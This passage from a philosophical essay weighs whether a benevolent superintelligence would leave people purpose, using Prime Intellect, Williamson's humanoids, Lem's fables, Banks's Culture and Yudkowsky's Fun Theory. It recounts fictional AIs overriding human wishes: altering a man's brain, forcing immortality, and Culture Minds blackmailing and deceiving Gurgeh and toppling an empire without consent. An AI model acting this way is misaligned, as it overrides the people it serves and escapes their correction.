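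The wiki TV Tropes explains that Prime Intellect soon moves humanity into a simulated world where nobody can come to harm. Everyone is immortal, and according to the bookseller Tattered Cover's blurb for the novel, the machine instantly provides "for every stated human desire". Almost everything is allowed, since Prime Intellect can undo any injury. Caroline is young and healthy again, and she hates it. She passes the time by having herself killed in elaborate ways, knowing that she will always come back.

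In an essay on the novel, Williams says that his characters are angry because they can no longer grow in any direction that interests them. Lawrence can't repair his own machine, and a character named Fred can't kill anybody. Fred's frustration gives us little reason to want a different machine, but Williams also explains the anger more generally by saying that happiness is a state whereas life is a process. He thinks people enjoy solving a Rubik's Cube because finishing it changes them. When he spent time in casinos with expert card counters, he noticed that those who had completely mastered blackjack were bored even while they won or lost tens of thousands of dollars an hour.

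This may be true of blackjack, which is simple enough to master, but it isn't obviously true of music or mathematics, where there may always be something harder to attempt. Williams anticipates this reply and says that immortals who keep growing would eventually run out of room, so they would occasionally have to "un-grow", perhaps by gradually forgetting things. If he is right, growth has a limit that has little to do with how kind or strong the guiding power is, though people could grow for a very long time before reaching it.

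*The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* also has more purpose in it than Caroline's complaint suggests. In a later chapter, she plans what will probably be years of hard work on a boat that can carry her across an ocean, even though Prime Intellect exists.

In the end Caroline and Lawrence overload Prime Intellect and wake in an empty world, apparently mortal. Williams says that another day of life is now worth working for because they can't be sure of having it. They may feel that way, but that doesn't show they are better off. Robbing a man of his savings could make his wages worth working for again, but it wouldn't make him better off.

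This renewed purpose comes with the loss of everyone else, including the people who liked living forever. According to Unearned Wisdom's *Book Summaries*, Lawrence grows old and dies, and Caroline begins to wonder whether she did the right thing. She hides what she knows about the old world from their struggling descendants, who could have used it. She imposes hardship on them without asking, as Prime Intellect did when it made people safe.

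Williams suggests another reading, in which the empty world is part of the simulation. On this reading, Prime Intellect has learned that what people ask for may not be what they need, and it has arranged a harder life for two people who needed one. Nobody would then have to lose anything permanently, and the machine's power would make the solution possible.

He blames Prime Intellect's design for most of the trouble. He says the Three Laws gave it only a way to respond to people's immediate desires, not a real ethical system. A machine with a better idea of human good could have let Caroline grow old and die when she wanted to, and left the others alone. But its power would still have made most of her work unnecessary.

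### Narrow benevolence

The benevolence of these powers is narrow, because each wants people to have part of what makes a life good and is indifferent to the rest. Mond cares about contentment and order, the humanoids about safety and cheerfulness, and Prime Intellect about survival and whatever people ask for.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, says that the robots in Williamson's story protect human life and prevent pain, but "care nothing for those other things that humans love, such as liberty". He thinks the same thing would happen to anyone who tried to govern an AI with a short list of moral principles. If human values were a sum of many separate parts, U1(x) + U2(x) + U3(x) and so on, where x is a way the world could be, a designer who copied the first ten parts perfectly would still have left out the eleventh to the 245th. A machine that maximized those ten would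 give up any amount of the others for a tiny gain in the ten, which is why Aurora can't have a piece of candy.

Defending benevolence by calling a bad outcome "narrow" is informative only if we can say what is missing and adding it would help. Adding liberty to the Prime Directive would help a great deal. Aurora would get her needles back, and Sledge would keep his memory. But some people would die in car crashes, so the humanoids would have to decide how many deaths a freedom was worth. A broader benevolence is harder to apply, and people would disagree about whether it had struck the right balance.

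Liberty would not help Gay, though. The humanoids already leave her free to play, and she stops because they play better. Caroline is also free to do nearly anything except die. Yudkowsky's diagnosis therefore explains the coercion in these stories very well but much less of the futility. The coercion counts against narrow benevolence, not benevolence in general. Gay's despair is closer to the argument about growth, because it needs only premises 1 and 2 and her belief, which could be mistaken, that playing is pointless unless she can be among the best. Banks's Culture novels explore the same worry through people who are free but whom machines outperform at almost everything.

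### Fiction as evidence

A story can show that a certain life repels us, and often why. Readers may not much mind when the humanoids take over the cooking, but they are likely to be horrified when the humanoids cut into Sledge's brain, even though he is happier afterwards. That reaction is some evidence that we care about more than how happy people feel, whether or not anyone could build a humanoid. A writer can refute the claim that a safe and contented life is always good by describing one that is bad.

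Whether people would react as the characters do is a factual question, but the author of each story has chosen the answer. Huxley admits in his foreword that, for dramatic effect, he often let the Savage speak more rationally than his upbringing would justify. Williamson's premise allowed more than one outcome. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids* describes the original story as chilling and says that the sequel "puts a more hopeful complexion on matters".

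The three writers reached similar conclusions, but this is also weak evidence because they weren't working independently. Stoddard, in *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, notes that science-fiction writers often comment on one another's stories, and Williams took his laws directly from Asimov. Huxley belonged to a tradition too. Farrell (2023), in *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness*, finds details in *Brave New World* that are eerily close to those in Yevgeny Zamyatin's earlier novel *We*. Huxley denied having read it, and Farrell thinks much of what the two books share comes from H. G. Wells.

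The stories may be too optimistic as forecasts about AI. Yudkowsky thinks that someone careless enough to give an AI such a crude goal would probably also make technical mistakes, and that the resulting machine would usually kill everyone. For example, an AI that learned its goal from pictures of smiling people might fill the solar system with tiny molecular smiles. He thinks Williamson's world could come about only if its builders had solved the harder technical problems and then failed to think about what people want.

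The stories also follow people who rebel, such as Sledge, Underhill, Caroline and the Savage, because someone who was cured of cancer at forty and spent the next three centuries gardening would be a poor subject for a novel. Sledge says he expected everyone except "a thwarted few" to be grateful for the humanoids, but Williamson never tells us what proportion were.

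## Lem's perfect civilisation that refuses to help

The humanoids and Prime Intellect do too much for people. In "Altruizine", a comic fable from *The Cyberiad*, the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem imagined a civilisation that has nearly unlimited power and does almost nothing for anyone. If a benevolent power would behave this way, premise 2 is false, and people would keep all their present reasons to learn and struggle.

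The heroes of the fables are Trurl and Klapaucius, two robot engineers who can build whatever they or their clients dream of. Culture.pl's *The Cyberiad* describes Trurl as an impatient practitioner and Klapaucius as a sceptic. Klapaucius finds the perfect civilisation.

### The Highest Possible Level of Development

The theory behind his discovery comes from another fable in the book, in which Klapaucius meets Chlorian, an old robot philosopher who is filthy, rusty and so poor that he rubs pieces of amber to get a little electricity. In the Spanish edition, Lem's *Ciberíada* (1965), Chlorian explains that he deduced the existence of a supremely advanced civilisation without ever seeing it. He reasoned that most civilisations must be at a middling level, with some behind and some ahead, and that one must have developed furthest, just as one person in any group is the tallest.

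Lem's "Altruizine" depicts a civilisation at the Highest Possible Level of Development. According to TV Tropes, its members are nearly omnipotent but do nothing all day, because they have realised that trying to change the universe is pointless. They maintain that nobody can force happiness on a civilisation, and that each one has to struggle to build its own society.

Chlorian's statistics don't show that the most advanced civilisation has reached the highest possible level of development. It may still have a lot to learn, just as the tallest person in a room may be quite short. If beings at the true limit of development couldn't make others happy, no one ever could. But if they are only more advanced than every other civilisation so far, a wiser one might succeed. They would find it hard to tell which was true once they had stopped trying.

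Chlorian himself had once taken the opposite view of what great power is for. In his first book, which nobody read, he argued that the universe is full of blunders because matter existed before there was anyone to think. He concluded that advanced civilisations should build the god that was missing at the start, an all-powerful machine for correcting evil.

### What altruizine does

A hermit named Bonhomius tries to make the whole cosmos happy with a drug called altruizine. It copies a person's sensations, emotions and moods into everyone within fifty yards, even through walls. Its discoverer predicts that it will bring brotherhood, cooperation and compassion to any society. A happy man's neighbours will share his happiness, so they will have a selfish reason to wish him well. If he gets hurt, they will rush to help him to spare themselves the pain.

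The drug causes widespread misery instead. When one man has a toothache, the people nearby rip out his tooth because they don't want to feel the pain.

The prediction fails because people who want a pain to stop don't necessarily want to help the person who has it. The neighbours could fetch a dentist, but they could also chase the man beyond Altruizine's fifty-yard range, or kill him. Altruizine also multiplies suffering, so if 200 people are within range, one toothache becomes 201. It multiplies pleasure in the same way, so it does nothing by itself to improve the balance between them.

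A compassionate neighbour wants the man to be well for his own sake, even from a mile away. Altruizine makes people feel his pain without making them care about him. A wiser power could have avoided this psychological mistake, perhaps by testing the drug on a few volunteers, so the drug's failure is weak evidence about whether happiness can come from outside.

### Happiness as a by-product

If happiness is only a pleasant feeling, the claim that nobody can impose it is false, since Huxley's World State does so with soma. The claim is more plausible for states of mind that people cannot reach by aiming at them. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster called these "states that are essentially by-products". They arise only as side effects of actions people take for other reasons, because trying to produce them gets in the way.

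Spontaneity is an example. Someone who tries to be spontaneous keeps checking how she is doing, which makes her stiff. If she is ordered to be spontaneous, she is only following an order. An insomniac who concentrates on falling asleep stays awake. John Stuart Mill thought the same was true of happiness, and wrote in his *Autobiography*, "Ask yourself whether you are happy, and you cease to be so."

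But other people can often bring about states in us that we can't bring about in ourselves. A good host makes a nervous guest spontaneous by asking her about something she loves. A father gets his son to sleep by reading to him. Friends can surprise someone with a party, which he couldn't do for himself. The aiming doesn't interfere with the state in these cases because someone else does it. A superintelligence would presumably be very good at bringing about such states, and it could also act on the brain directly.

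Only some of these states would survive if the person learned how they came about. The boy will still fall asleep if he knows why his father is reading. A man who is proud of winning a chess match will lose his pride if he learns the AI told his opponent to lose. The AI could keep this secret, but a good AI has moral reasons not to fill people's lives with deceptions. People who knew such an AI existed would also have some reason to doubt all their victories.

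Even in secret, the AI couldn't give the man a fair win by having his opponent lose on purpose, because the match wouldn't be fair. The same intrinsic limit applied to Hick's earned character. It doesn't apply to sleep, good company or freedom from pain, which make up a large part of ordinary happiness.

### Letting a society build itself

The beings also claim that a society has to build itself. If this means that a society built by someone else isn't self-built, it is true by definition and matters only if being self-built is valuable. If it means that institutions from outside don't last, Japan's post-war constitution is a counterexample. American occupation officials drafted most of it in 1946, and the Japanese kept it unamended for decades. Japanese voters, judges and politicians still had to make it work, so outside help didn't rule out self-government.

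Elster's argument gives Lem's beings some support. Taking part in politics may educate citizens, but he argues that it does so as a by-product of trying to reach good decisions. If an AI decided everything and let people hold debates only because debating was good for them, they would soon stop taking the debates seriously. A power that wants people to learn to govern themselves must therefore leave them some decisions that matter. This limit is intrinsic, but it doesn't justify leaving people with smallpox.

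In his novel *Eden* (1959), Lem had already written about whether outsiders should free an oppressed society (Jarzębski, 1977, *Stanislaw Lem, Rationalist and Visionary*). Astronauts land on a planet whose hidden rulers have tried to breed a better population and are now killing the failures. The rulers control the language, so people can only call the victims "sick". The crew consider liberating the planet but decide to fly home. One of them says that liberation would begin with killing, and that they would end up killing anyone who opposed the inhabitants' benefactors. He adds that the inhabitants are not lost children for visitors to lead by the hand. The ship's engineer protests that this reasoning could justify anything.

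The crew have good reasons to be cautious, since they understand the inhabitants only as well as their computer can translate and would have to fight their way through. Neither reason need apply to a superintelligence, which could learn the language and might disarm the killers without hurting anybody. If it still flew home, the engineer's protest would be much harder to answer.

### Remedies with side effects

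Like altruizine, the remedy in Lem's *Return from the Stars* (1961) does harm. Every child undergoes "betrization", a procedure that removes aggressive instincts. It works, but it also destroys the ability to take risks, and people give up exploring space without feeling that they have lost anything. Jarzębski writes that this society seems abominable to astronauts who return after many years away, although the hero eventually accepts it.

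Whether a wiser power could avoid this side effect depends on how aggression and boldness are related. If they are separate traits that share some wiring in the brain, a more precise procedure could remove aggression and leave boldness intact. But if boldness is partly a willingness to fight, no procedure could remove aggression and keep all of someone's boldness. A guiding power therefore couldn't rely on a general rule that every remedy creates a new harm, and would have to examine each case separately.

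*The Cyberiad* even contains a remedy that succeeds. Trurl and Klapaucius visit two neighbouring kingdoms whose kings both want new weapons. Each engineer persuades his king to fit the soldiers with a plug in front and a socket behind, so that a whole army can join into a single mind. The kings get the perfect discipline they expect, but the joined minds also become more intelligent as they grow, and soon companies are shouting to one another through the barracks windows about the nature of truth. The armies become so wise that they do not fight when they meet.

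The soldiers lose their separate minds without being asked, and the engineers deceive both kings. It is still hard to believe that everyone would have been better off with the war. Outside fiction, vaccination had eradicated smallpox by 1980, and its side effects were tiny compared with the disease. A civilisation that concluded from its failures that helping never works would be generalising from an unrepresentative sample.

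### A being that has everything

Even a selfish being whose needs are all met can still have wishes. So the beings' idleness doesn't follow from their having everything they could want, which is another explanation Lem's story suggests. In another of the fables, Trurl works for King Krool, whose engineers have already solved every significant problem, as *Cybernetics and a Humanistic Fiction* (Rothfork, 1977) describes them. Krool is bored, so he wants a quarry that will be a real challenge to hunt.

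The explanation fails for a benevolent being, because someone who wants other people's lives to go well doesn't have everything she wants while they are in agony. In Plato's *Timaeus*, the maker of the world creates it because he is good and free of envy, and wants everything else to be as good as possible. Being satisfied with one's own condition can also make it easier to help, since helping takes away nothing one needs. If Lem's beings have no reason to act, they have stopped caring about others, so they are no longer examples of the power described in premise 2.

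### Relieving plain misery

The main objection to complete non-intervention is that nobody would call it kind. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that if we can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything of comparable importance, we ought to do it. In his example, a passer-by can save a child from drowning in a shallow pond but will get his clothes muddy. Lem's beings could help Chlorian with even less sacrifice. He is rubbing amber in a hut, while the civilisation whose existence he deduced could give him all the electricity he needs.

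The reasons for holding back hardly apply to him. Giving him electricity wouldn't impose happiness on him, because he would welcome it and could refuse it. It wouldn't build his society for him, and the possible side effects are small. It would stop his creaking, though he might still be miserable because nobody reads his books.

Klapaucius accepts something like this distinction. In a later story, when Trurl wants to programme happiness, Klapaucius reminds him of what happened to Bonhomius and warns that such noble projects always end in tragedy. But he grants that one can ease the cares of life, see that justice is done and rekindle dying suns. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper similarly urged governments to fight avoidable suffering and leave the pursuit of happiness to individuals. People agree more about what is wrong with a toothache than about what makes a life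 happy, so a power that only relieves suffering is less likely to force its own ideal on anyone.

A defender of complete refusal could reply that a power that cures toothaches will want to prevent them, and will soon be taking away Aurora's sweets, as the humanoids did. But the humanoids overruled people, and a power wise enough to be worth worrying about should be able to distinguish that from curing someone who asks.

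A better argument for the defender is that if a kind power had always cured toothaches, no one would have invented dentistry. That is a real loss if growth is valuable for its own sake, but avoiding it would have required centuries of pain for patients, most of whom would never become dentists. A power could withdraw only partly, as Yudkowsky proposes, and still leave people plenty of other difficult things to do.

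### What Lem leaves undecided

Lem doesn't tell readers whether to admire his perfect civilisation. Its members would lie around all day whether they had learned from experience that help is useless or had grown lazy and found a respectable excuse. Bonhomius's failure shows only that he should not have tried to help, not that they are right to refuse, because he is a hermit with a badly designed drug.

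Lem often mocked both sides of a dispute. Philosophy Now describes a story in which a sage, worried about the deadly effects of technological progress, teaches the people of one planet to get their energy from electric eels. It satirises both environmentalists with unlimited faith in clean technology and those who expect technological progress to make people happy. Jarzębski thinks that after 1956 Lem raised difficult questions more than he answered them, unlike in his early novels, where science and a just society were going to give everyone on Earth a life of plenty.

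## Banks's Culture, where people live beside far greater minds

Lem's perfect beings leave everyone alone, but the machines in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels help almost anyone who asks. Unlike Williamson's humanoids, these machines don't confiscate people's skates. Banks, a Scottish writer, published ten books about the Culture between 1987 and 2012. Norman's *The Culture of "The Culture"* quotes his description of it as a "personal utopia". Several technology executives admire it too. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) names Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos and Sam Altman as declared readers of Banks. The Culture is a useful test because its people are free as well as comfortable, so if their lives still lack something, coercion is probably not the reason.

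### A society without necessary work

*A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes a civilisation of thirty trillion people, most of whom live on huge artificial rings called Orbitals. Factories run themselves, and human labour is "indistinguishable from play, or a hobby". People are born healthy, can switch off pain, and have glands in their heads that release mood-changing drugs on command. They usually live 350 to 400 years, and their education continues until they die.

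Minds, which are AIs far more intelligent than any human, run the ships and Orbitals. Citizens can call a vote on any issue, but a machine usually carries out the result. No starship needs a human crew, and Banks says the humans aboard rank "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". The Culture has no laws. A murderer is offered treatment, and a drone follows him for the rest of his life to make sure he never kills again. Some people choose to live beyond the usual lifespan, either through biological immortality or by having their personalities transcribed into AIs.

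Premise 1 is therefore close to true in the Culture, and premise 2 is true of nearly everything that people request. People there need reasons to learn and practise other than achieving something a Mind couldn't. In a passage that Quotewise reproduces, Banks lists some of their pursuits, including romance, dead languages, impossible problems, and climbing high mountains without a safety harness.

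### The wish not to feel useless

Banks introduced this society through one of its enemies. Horza, the main character of *Consider Phlebas* (1987), is a shape-changing spy for the Idirans, a race of religious conquerors, although he doesn't share their faith. He thinks they are at least on the side of biological life, whereas the people of the Culture have let machines rule them and become an evolutionary dead end. He also expects the Minds to notice one day how wasteful their humans are. Bella Caledonia's *Iain Banks & The Culture* (2011) reads the plot as gradually undermining Horza's prejudices, until he realises he has been fighting for the wrong side.

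His fear about waste is that the Minds will stop being benevolent, but the charge that people have reached a dead end would apply however kind the Minds were, and Banks partly concedes it. The narrator of *Consider Phlebas* says that the Culture can satisfy every desire from its own resources except "the urge not to feel useless". For that, it relies on Contact, a section that studies less advanced civilisations and sometimes interferes in their history for their own good.

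Few citizens work for Contact, but Banks says its good works let the rest feel "vicariously useful". He also suggests that automated industry could leave people as much supervising to do as they want. But a supervisor who learned that her factory needed her only because someone had arranged it that way would have reason to feel more useless than before.

The wish to be useful can also be dangerous. According to an appendix to *Consider Phlebas*, the Idirans' conquests threatened Contact's work, so the Culture had to fight or give up the one activity that let its people enjoy their comfort with a clear conscience. The war caused more than 850 billion casualties. The Culture had better reasons to resist the Idirans than its own peace of mind, but people who need to rescue others to feel worthwhile have a motive to look for people to rescue.

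Very few humans are directly useful to the Minds. One of them, Fal 'Ngeestra, has hunches about complicated situations that nearly always turn out right, and the Minds consult her. She is one of a few dozen such people among trillions, so almost no one else can expect to be useful in this way.

### Gurgeh's game

Jernau Gurgeh, the hero of *The Player of Games* (1988), is one of the Culture's greatest game players. He enjoys winning because "I'm me; I'm one of the best" (Goodreads, *The Player of Games Quotes*). But he has become bored, and he tells an old drone that individuals no longer make any difference, which is why everyone can live so safely. He then lets a different drone help him cheat in a match against a talented girl, because he wants a perfect win that no Culture player has ever achieved. The drone uses this to blackmail him into accepting a mission for Contact.

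The mission takes Gurgeh to the Empire of Azad, where people compete for power through a game so complex and lifelike that the winner becomes emperor. His play now has consequences, because his opponents may try to have him killed and each victory embarrasses the regime. A drone takes him through a city at night to show him how the empire treats its weakest people. Rotella (2024), in *VURT YOUR ENTHUSIASM (4)*, considers this scene crucial. By the time Gurgeh faces the emperor, he is playing better than ever. He is about to win when the emperor turns to violence and is killed, and the empire soon collapses.

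Gurgeh then learns that Special Circumstances, Contact's secret branch, had planned this all along. The last lines of the book reveal that the drone who blackmailed him was also the one who accompanied him to Azad, but he never finds this out.

Gurgeh had stopped improving at home, but he improved enormously once a game mattered. This is some evidence that games without consequences weren't enough for him, although the case of one bored champion is little evidence about the Culture's other players. It is also unclear how much credit he deserves. The Minds chose the opponent and the stakes, and arranged the temptation that got him to go, but he played the moves himself and could have lost.

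They also had a reason to send a human. The Azadians believed their game showed who was fit to rule, and losing to a man from a soft and peaceful society undermined that belief in a way that losing to a machine probably would not have. A Mind might have been the better player but the wrong choice. Special Circumstances could presumably have overthrown the emperor by force, so it needed Gurgeh only because it wanted the empire to lose faith in itself.

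### Ziller and the mountain climbers

In *Look to Windward* (2000), Mahrai Ziller, an alien composer, lives in exile on the Orbital Masaq'. The Mind that runs it, known as the Hub, talks to him through an avatar. When he learns that the Hub could write music like his, he asks what the point is of anyone else writing a symphony. Goodreads' *Look to Windward Quotes* gives most of the exchange.

The avatar first answers that the composer gets the feeling of achievement. Ziller sets this aside and asks what the point would be for the listeners. The avatar says they would know that one of their own species had written the piece. Ziller asks what follows if nobody told them, or if they didn't care. The avatar replies that if nobody told them, someone is concealing information and the comparison isn't complete. If they didn't care, they would be unlike any group of humans it has met.

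The avatar then tells Ziller to think like a mountain climber. Some people sweat for days and risk their lives to reach a summit, only to find friends who came by aircraft having a picnic there. The climbers could have flown too if they had wanted only the view, but "It is the struggle that they crave." Ziller isn't entirely persuaded, and still wonders whether he should teach himself to enjoy flying to somebody else's summit.

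Ziller is right to hesitate, because he asked about the listeners and the comparison is about the composer. The listeners are more like passengers who want the view. If a Mind's symphony sounds just as good, Ziller's struggle gives them no reason to prefer his music, unless they care who wrote it. The avatar thinks they do, but its explanation doesn't fit Ziller very well, since his audience on Masaq' is mostly human and he isn't. They may instead value his music because a mortal creature with limited abilities, whatever its species, worked hard on it.

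The comparison works much better for Ziller's own reasons to compose. Like an Everest climb, his work can be unnecessary and still worth doing, contrary to premise 3. Composing also has one advantage over climbing to a summit that already exists, because this particular symphony won't exist unless Ziller writes it or a Mind happens to write the same one.

The avatar also says it is rather rude to land on a summit while people are still struggling up to it, and that those who flew should share their picnic and express awe at the climb. The Hub seems to follow this rule, since it could fill Masaq' with symphonies in Ziller's style but doesn't.

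### Yudkowsky and the extra lion

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky (2008) calls Banks "the one to beat" among writers of science-fiction utopias, but finds life in the Culture neither very challenging nor very surprising. Its complicated games have no lasting effect on the players' lives. Anyone who wants something asks a Mind, which provides it and never tells people to work it out for themselves. People also don't seem to get any smarter in four centuries, although Yudkowsky thinks it obvious that they should grow into Minds. He suspects that this lack of growth is connected with their willingness to die.

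Some of this is by choice. Banks says the Culture has had periods when people altered their genes extensively and connected themselves closely to machines, and that they have returned, "probably temporarily", to something more traditional. In the later novels, whole civilisations can also "Sublime", or leave the material universe for a higher kind of existence. Yudkowsky refuses to count Subliming as part of the story because he thinks it makes nonsense of the earlier books, in which both sides of the Idiran war could have used the extra intelligence.

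Yudkowsky's main objection is to the Minds themselves, and he explains it through C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. Four children enter Narnia and help to defeat the White Witch. But the lion Aslan, who represents Christ, has gathered an army before they arrive, and he is the one who kills her. Yudkowsky says that the children are "just along for the ride" and that the story would make more sense without Aslan.

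This is a little unfair to Edmund, one of the four. He smashes the Witch's wand during the battle, and his brother says they would have lost without him. But Edmund's courage makes a difference because Aslan hasn't arrived yet, which is close to Yudkowsky's point.

Yudkowsky thinks the main trouble with the Culture is the presence of the Minds, rather than the way they meddle with people and use them, as they used Gurgeh. The Minds don't need the humans, he says, "and yet the humans need to be needed". He asks readers whether, if they had the Culture's health, wealth and freedom, along with the chance to grow, they would also want powerful new superintelligences living nearby. He expects many of them to prefer that people remain "the main characters".

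He also doesn't think Contact's good works can fill the gap, because the Minds could do them faster and better, and there may eventually be no victims left to help. He argues, convincingly, that a life must be good enough to justify itself. If everyone's life were worthwhile only because they helped others, it would be hard to see what the help was for. But it doesn't follow that helping is a poor way to spend a good life. A citizen can join Contact because she cares about the people it helps, without thinking that the work justifies her existence.

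Yudkowsky offers two remedies: keep superintelligences from living among humans, or create people with different emotions who wouldn't feel overshadowed. He prefers the first for everyone alive now, who could grow more intelligent at a comfortable pace and then decide what kinds of mind to create. He still wants a superintelligence to exist, but he wants the first superintelligence to be "nonsentient", with enormous power but no experiences and no life of its own. The background rules he later proposed are one way for such a machine to help without taking over.

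### Being overshadowed and being helped

A greater mind might help people by supplying something they would otherwise have had to get for themselves. It might also overshadow them by being so much abler that their own efforts seem small. People often confuse the two. A neighbour who wins chess tournaments can overshadow a keen amateur without doing anything for her, while an anonymous donor can pay her rent without making her efforts seem small.

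A power can therefore overshadow people even after it stops helping them. If everyone knew about Lem's perfect civilisation, a scientist who spent her life on a problem would know that its idle inhabitants had solved it long ago. She would still need to solve it herself, since they wouldn't tell her the answer, but she might feel like a child doing a puzzle that the adults had already finished. Denying premise 2 would restore her usefulness but wouldn't remove this feeling.

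Yudkowsky's nonsentient machine is meant to help people without overshadowing them. Whether it would succeed depends on what bothers them. An unconscious machine isn't an artist, so it may not upset Ziller if he minds that somebody else is a greater artist. But its lack of consciousness makes no difference if he minds that better symphonies than his are available on request.

The most direct reply to Yudkowsky is that a person can be outclassed and still have worth. Nearly everyone is already outclassed at nearly everything. A man whose neighbour is a wiser and more patient father would be wrong to conclude that his own children have no use for him, because they want *him*. Yudkowsky could accept this. He believes the universe is large enough to contain vast numbers of minds greater than his, and says this doesn't trouble him, so he objects only to having them nearby.

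*Varieties of Doom* (2025), an essay by a writer who signs as jdp, takes a similar view of why superior minds are hard to live with. It says people can barely tolerate genius even now, and manage it because the geniuses are safely elsewhere, in a tower or a laboratory. But jdp's worry goes further than Yudkowsky's, because a machine that was also wiser and kinder than any human might be better company. People could then "wallow alone" in their inferiority while their friends spent time with the machine. Such a machine threatens the father in a way that the neighbour doesn't, because his children might come to prefer it to him.

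The people in Banks's Culture haven't reached that point. Banks says they mostly live in groups of friends and relatives from several generations, although they could presumably talk to a Mind all day. Since he invented them, this shows only that such a life is imaginable.

The Minds may need humans after all, if only as people to protect. In *Look to Windward*, the Hub tells Ziller that it killed people in a war eight hundred years earlier, and that it means to atone by protecting the "fragile little bodies" on Masaq' for as long as they want it to. That role may not satisfy people who need to be needed, because the Hub values them for being alive and easily hurt, not for anything they learn or achieve.

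### Who wants to be the main character?

Several readers who commented on *Amputation of Destiny* thought the wish to be a main character was largely a wish for status. One said he would never have been the main character anyway and only wanted the story to continue. If the complaint is only about status, removing the Minds would do little good. Only one of ten billion people can be the best composer, so everyone else would be disappointed with or without a machine.

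But Yudkowsky's complaint contains a second wish, for people to decide for themselves what the future will be like. Everyone could share in that decision, as voters share in an election even though no single vote is likely to settle it. People can want this without wanting to be better than anybody, and the Minds wouldn't have to go away as long as they left the large decisions to people. The Culture has referendums for this purpose, but Banks describes its levers of power as widely distributed "and very short", and Special Circumstances doesn't seem to have held a referendum before it brought down an empire.

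Another commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* argued that humans can't safely do without the Minds. On this view, people who seek glory and power have destroyed many civilisations, and the Culture survives because something stronger keeps such people in check. Banks gives his Minds this job. The Culture diverts most of its megalomaniacs into elaborate games, and if one takes a starship and tries to set himself up as god of a backward planet, Contact can follow and stop him.

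This is a good argument for having a guardian but a weak one for having the Minds in particular, since Yudkowsky's nonsentient machine could also stop a would-be emperor. The Minds also run the cities and talk to composers about the point of music. A guardian that acted only against tyrants would leave people much more to do, but it would not satisfy Sparrow, because nobody could overthrow it either.

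### Growing at different speeds

If the Minds were removed and people gradually became more intelligent themselves, they wouldn't all want to grow at the same speed, as a commenter called Zubon pointed out. Among six billion people, somebody would want to become as powerful as a Mind immediately, and everyone else would then be living beside a superintelligence again, though one that used to be human.

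Yudkowsky replied that time could pass at different rates for different people if their minds ran on computers. Suppose Ann wants to double her abilities every year and Ben wants to double his every ten years. If Ann's mind runs at a tenth of the speed of Ben's, she lives through one year while he lives through ten, so both double in the same calendar period while growing at the pace that feels right to them. He also suggested keeping people who grow too fast apart from everyone else.

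Both solutions have drawbacks. If Ben talked to Ann for an hour, she would experience only six minutes of it, so they could hardly stay friends unless one of them changed speed. Another commenter predicted that people would split into groups that couldn't easily mix. People might also alter their own preferences to gain an advantage. Some power would have to set everyone's speed and enforce the rules, and it would decide how fast anyone could become wiser, even if it never composed a symphony itself. Giving everyone the same steadily rising level of ability would avoid these problems, but then nobody could stand out by growing.

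Zubon's objection also suggests that the problem has little to do with machines. If Ann became ten thousand times as clever as Ben, he would have as much reason to feel overshadowed as if she were an AI. He might mind less if he could still catch up. Living beside greater minds is very different for someone who can expect to become one, so Yudkowsky's complaint about growth has more weight than his complaint about the Minds' presence.

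### People who wouldn't mind

The second remedy is to create people who aren't bothered by living beside greater minds. Huxley's World State also designs its people, but its stunted workers lose abilities they would have been better off with. A person who can admire someone far more talented without feeling diminished has lost no such ability, and we already think well of people like that. But designers who could remove envy could also remove the wish to have any say in one's own life, and the people they made might look equally contented from the outside.

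The remedy also does nothing for people who already exist, unless they agree to be changed. One commenter on *Amputation of Destiny* proposed surrounding them with new people who care little about status, so that each of the originals could feel exceptional. *Varieties of Doom* describes *Friendship Is Optimal*, a story that goes further. In it, a superintelligence named CelestAI uploads human minds into a world of cartoon ponies and creates a circle of friends for each of them. These friends are full people, made to be ideal companions for that one person. The essay suggests that she does this because people would resent watching her be better than them all day, and that she is probably right to expect them to get lost in their new social lives and forget what lay behind them.

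These friends really would need the person they were made for. If she found out why they needed her, she might feel about them as the supervisor would about the factory arranged to need her. But she would find it harder to walk away, because her friends would miss her.

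## Yudkowsky's proposal that the AI set rules and withdraw

Four days after he criticised the Culture, Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence could help people without crowding them out by improving the rules of the world they live in and then leaving them alone. This contradicts premise 2 because it is benevolent restraint, in which a power holds back for the sake of the people it could help. Lem's perfect beings also hold back, but Yudkowsky's superintelligence would do a great deal of good first.

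Yudkowsky made the suggestion in Fun Theory, a series of essays he wrote in December 2008 and January 2009 about what would make a future worth living in. According to the reference page *Fun Theory*, "fun" includes love, learning and challenge as well as pleasure. He also meant the series as an answer to theodicies like Hick's. He agrees that freedom, responsibility and self-reliance are good, but thinks that a designer who cared about them would have built a much better world than ours. So he can accept that people need dependable laws and some difficulty without defending famine.

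### Better work and stronger people

In "High Challenge", Yudkowsky imagines a future in which machines do all the work and people play computer games. The games take effort, so somebody writes a program to play the hard parts. Making the games easy would be simpler, and the process ends with people staring forever at a screen that reads "YOU WIN". He concludes that people shouldn't want to get rid of work as such. *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), his summary of the series, recommends clearing out "low-quality drudgery to make way for high-quality challenge".

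Yudkowsky doesn't think every challenge is worth keeping. If a scientist has worked on a cure for cancer for twenty years, and an alien superintelligence offers her one for thirty dollars, she should buy it, because the point of her work is to get rid of cancer. A race is different. A runner who got the medal by pressing a button would miss the point of entering. Yudkowsky therefore denies premise 3 for some activities and accepts something close to it for others. Many activities are a mixture, and the scientist may miss her research even though she was right to buy the cure.

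"Living By Your Own Strength" is about skills. Hunter-gatherers made their own bows, baskets and flutes, whereas people now depend on tools that they don't understand and couldn't make. According to a summary of the essay, civilisation currently needs this specialisation, but people with power to spare could use it to develop new strengths of their own. One reader asked whether anyone would really rather make her own tools than buy good ones and get on with what she wants to learn. That is a fair question, because a violinist who had to build her own violin would spend years on carpentry that she might not enjoy. Yudkowsky's ideal is more attractive if people can choose which strengths to acquire and live long enough to acquire several.

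### How help can do harm

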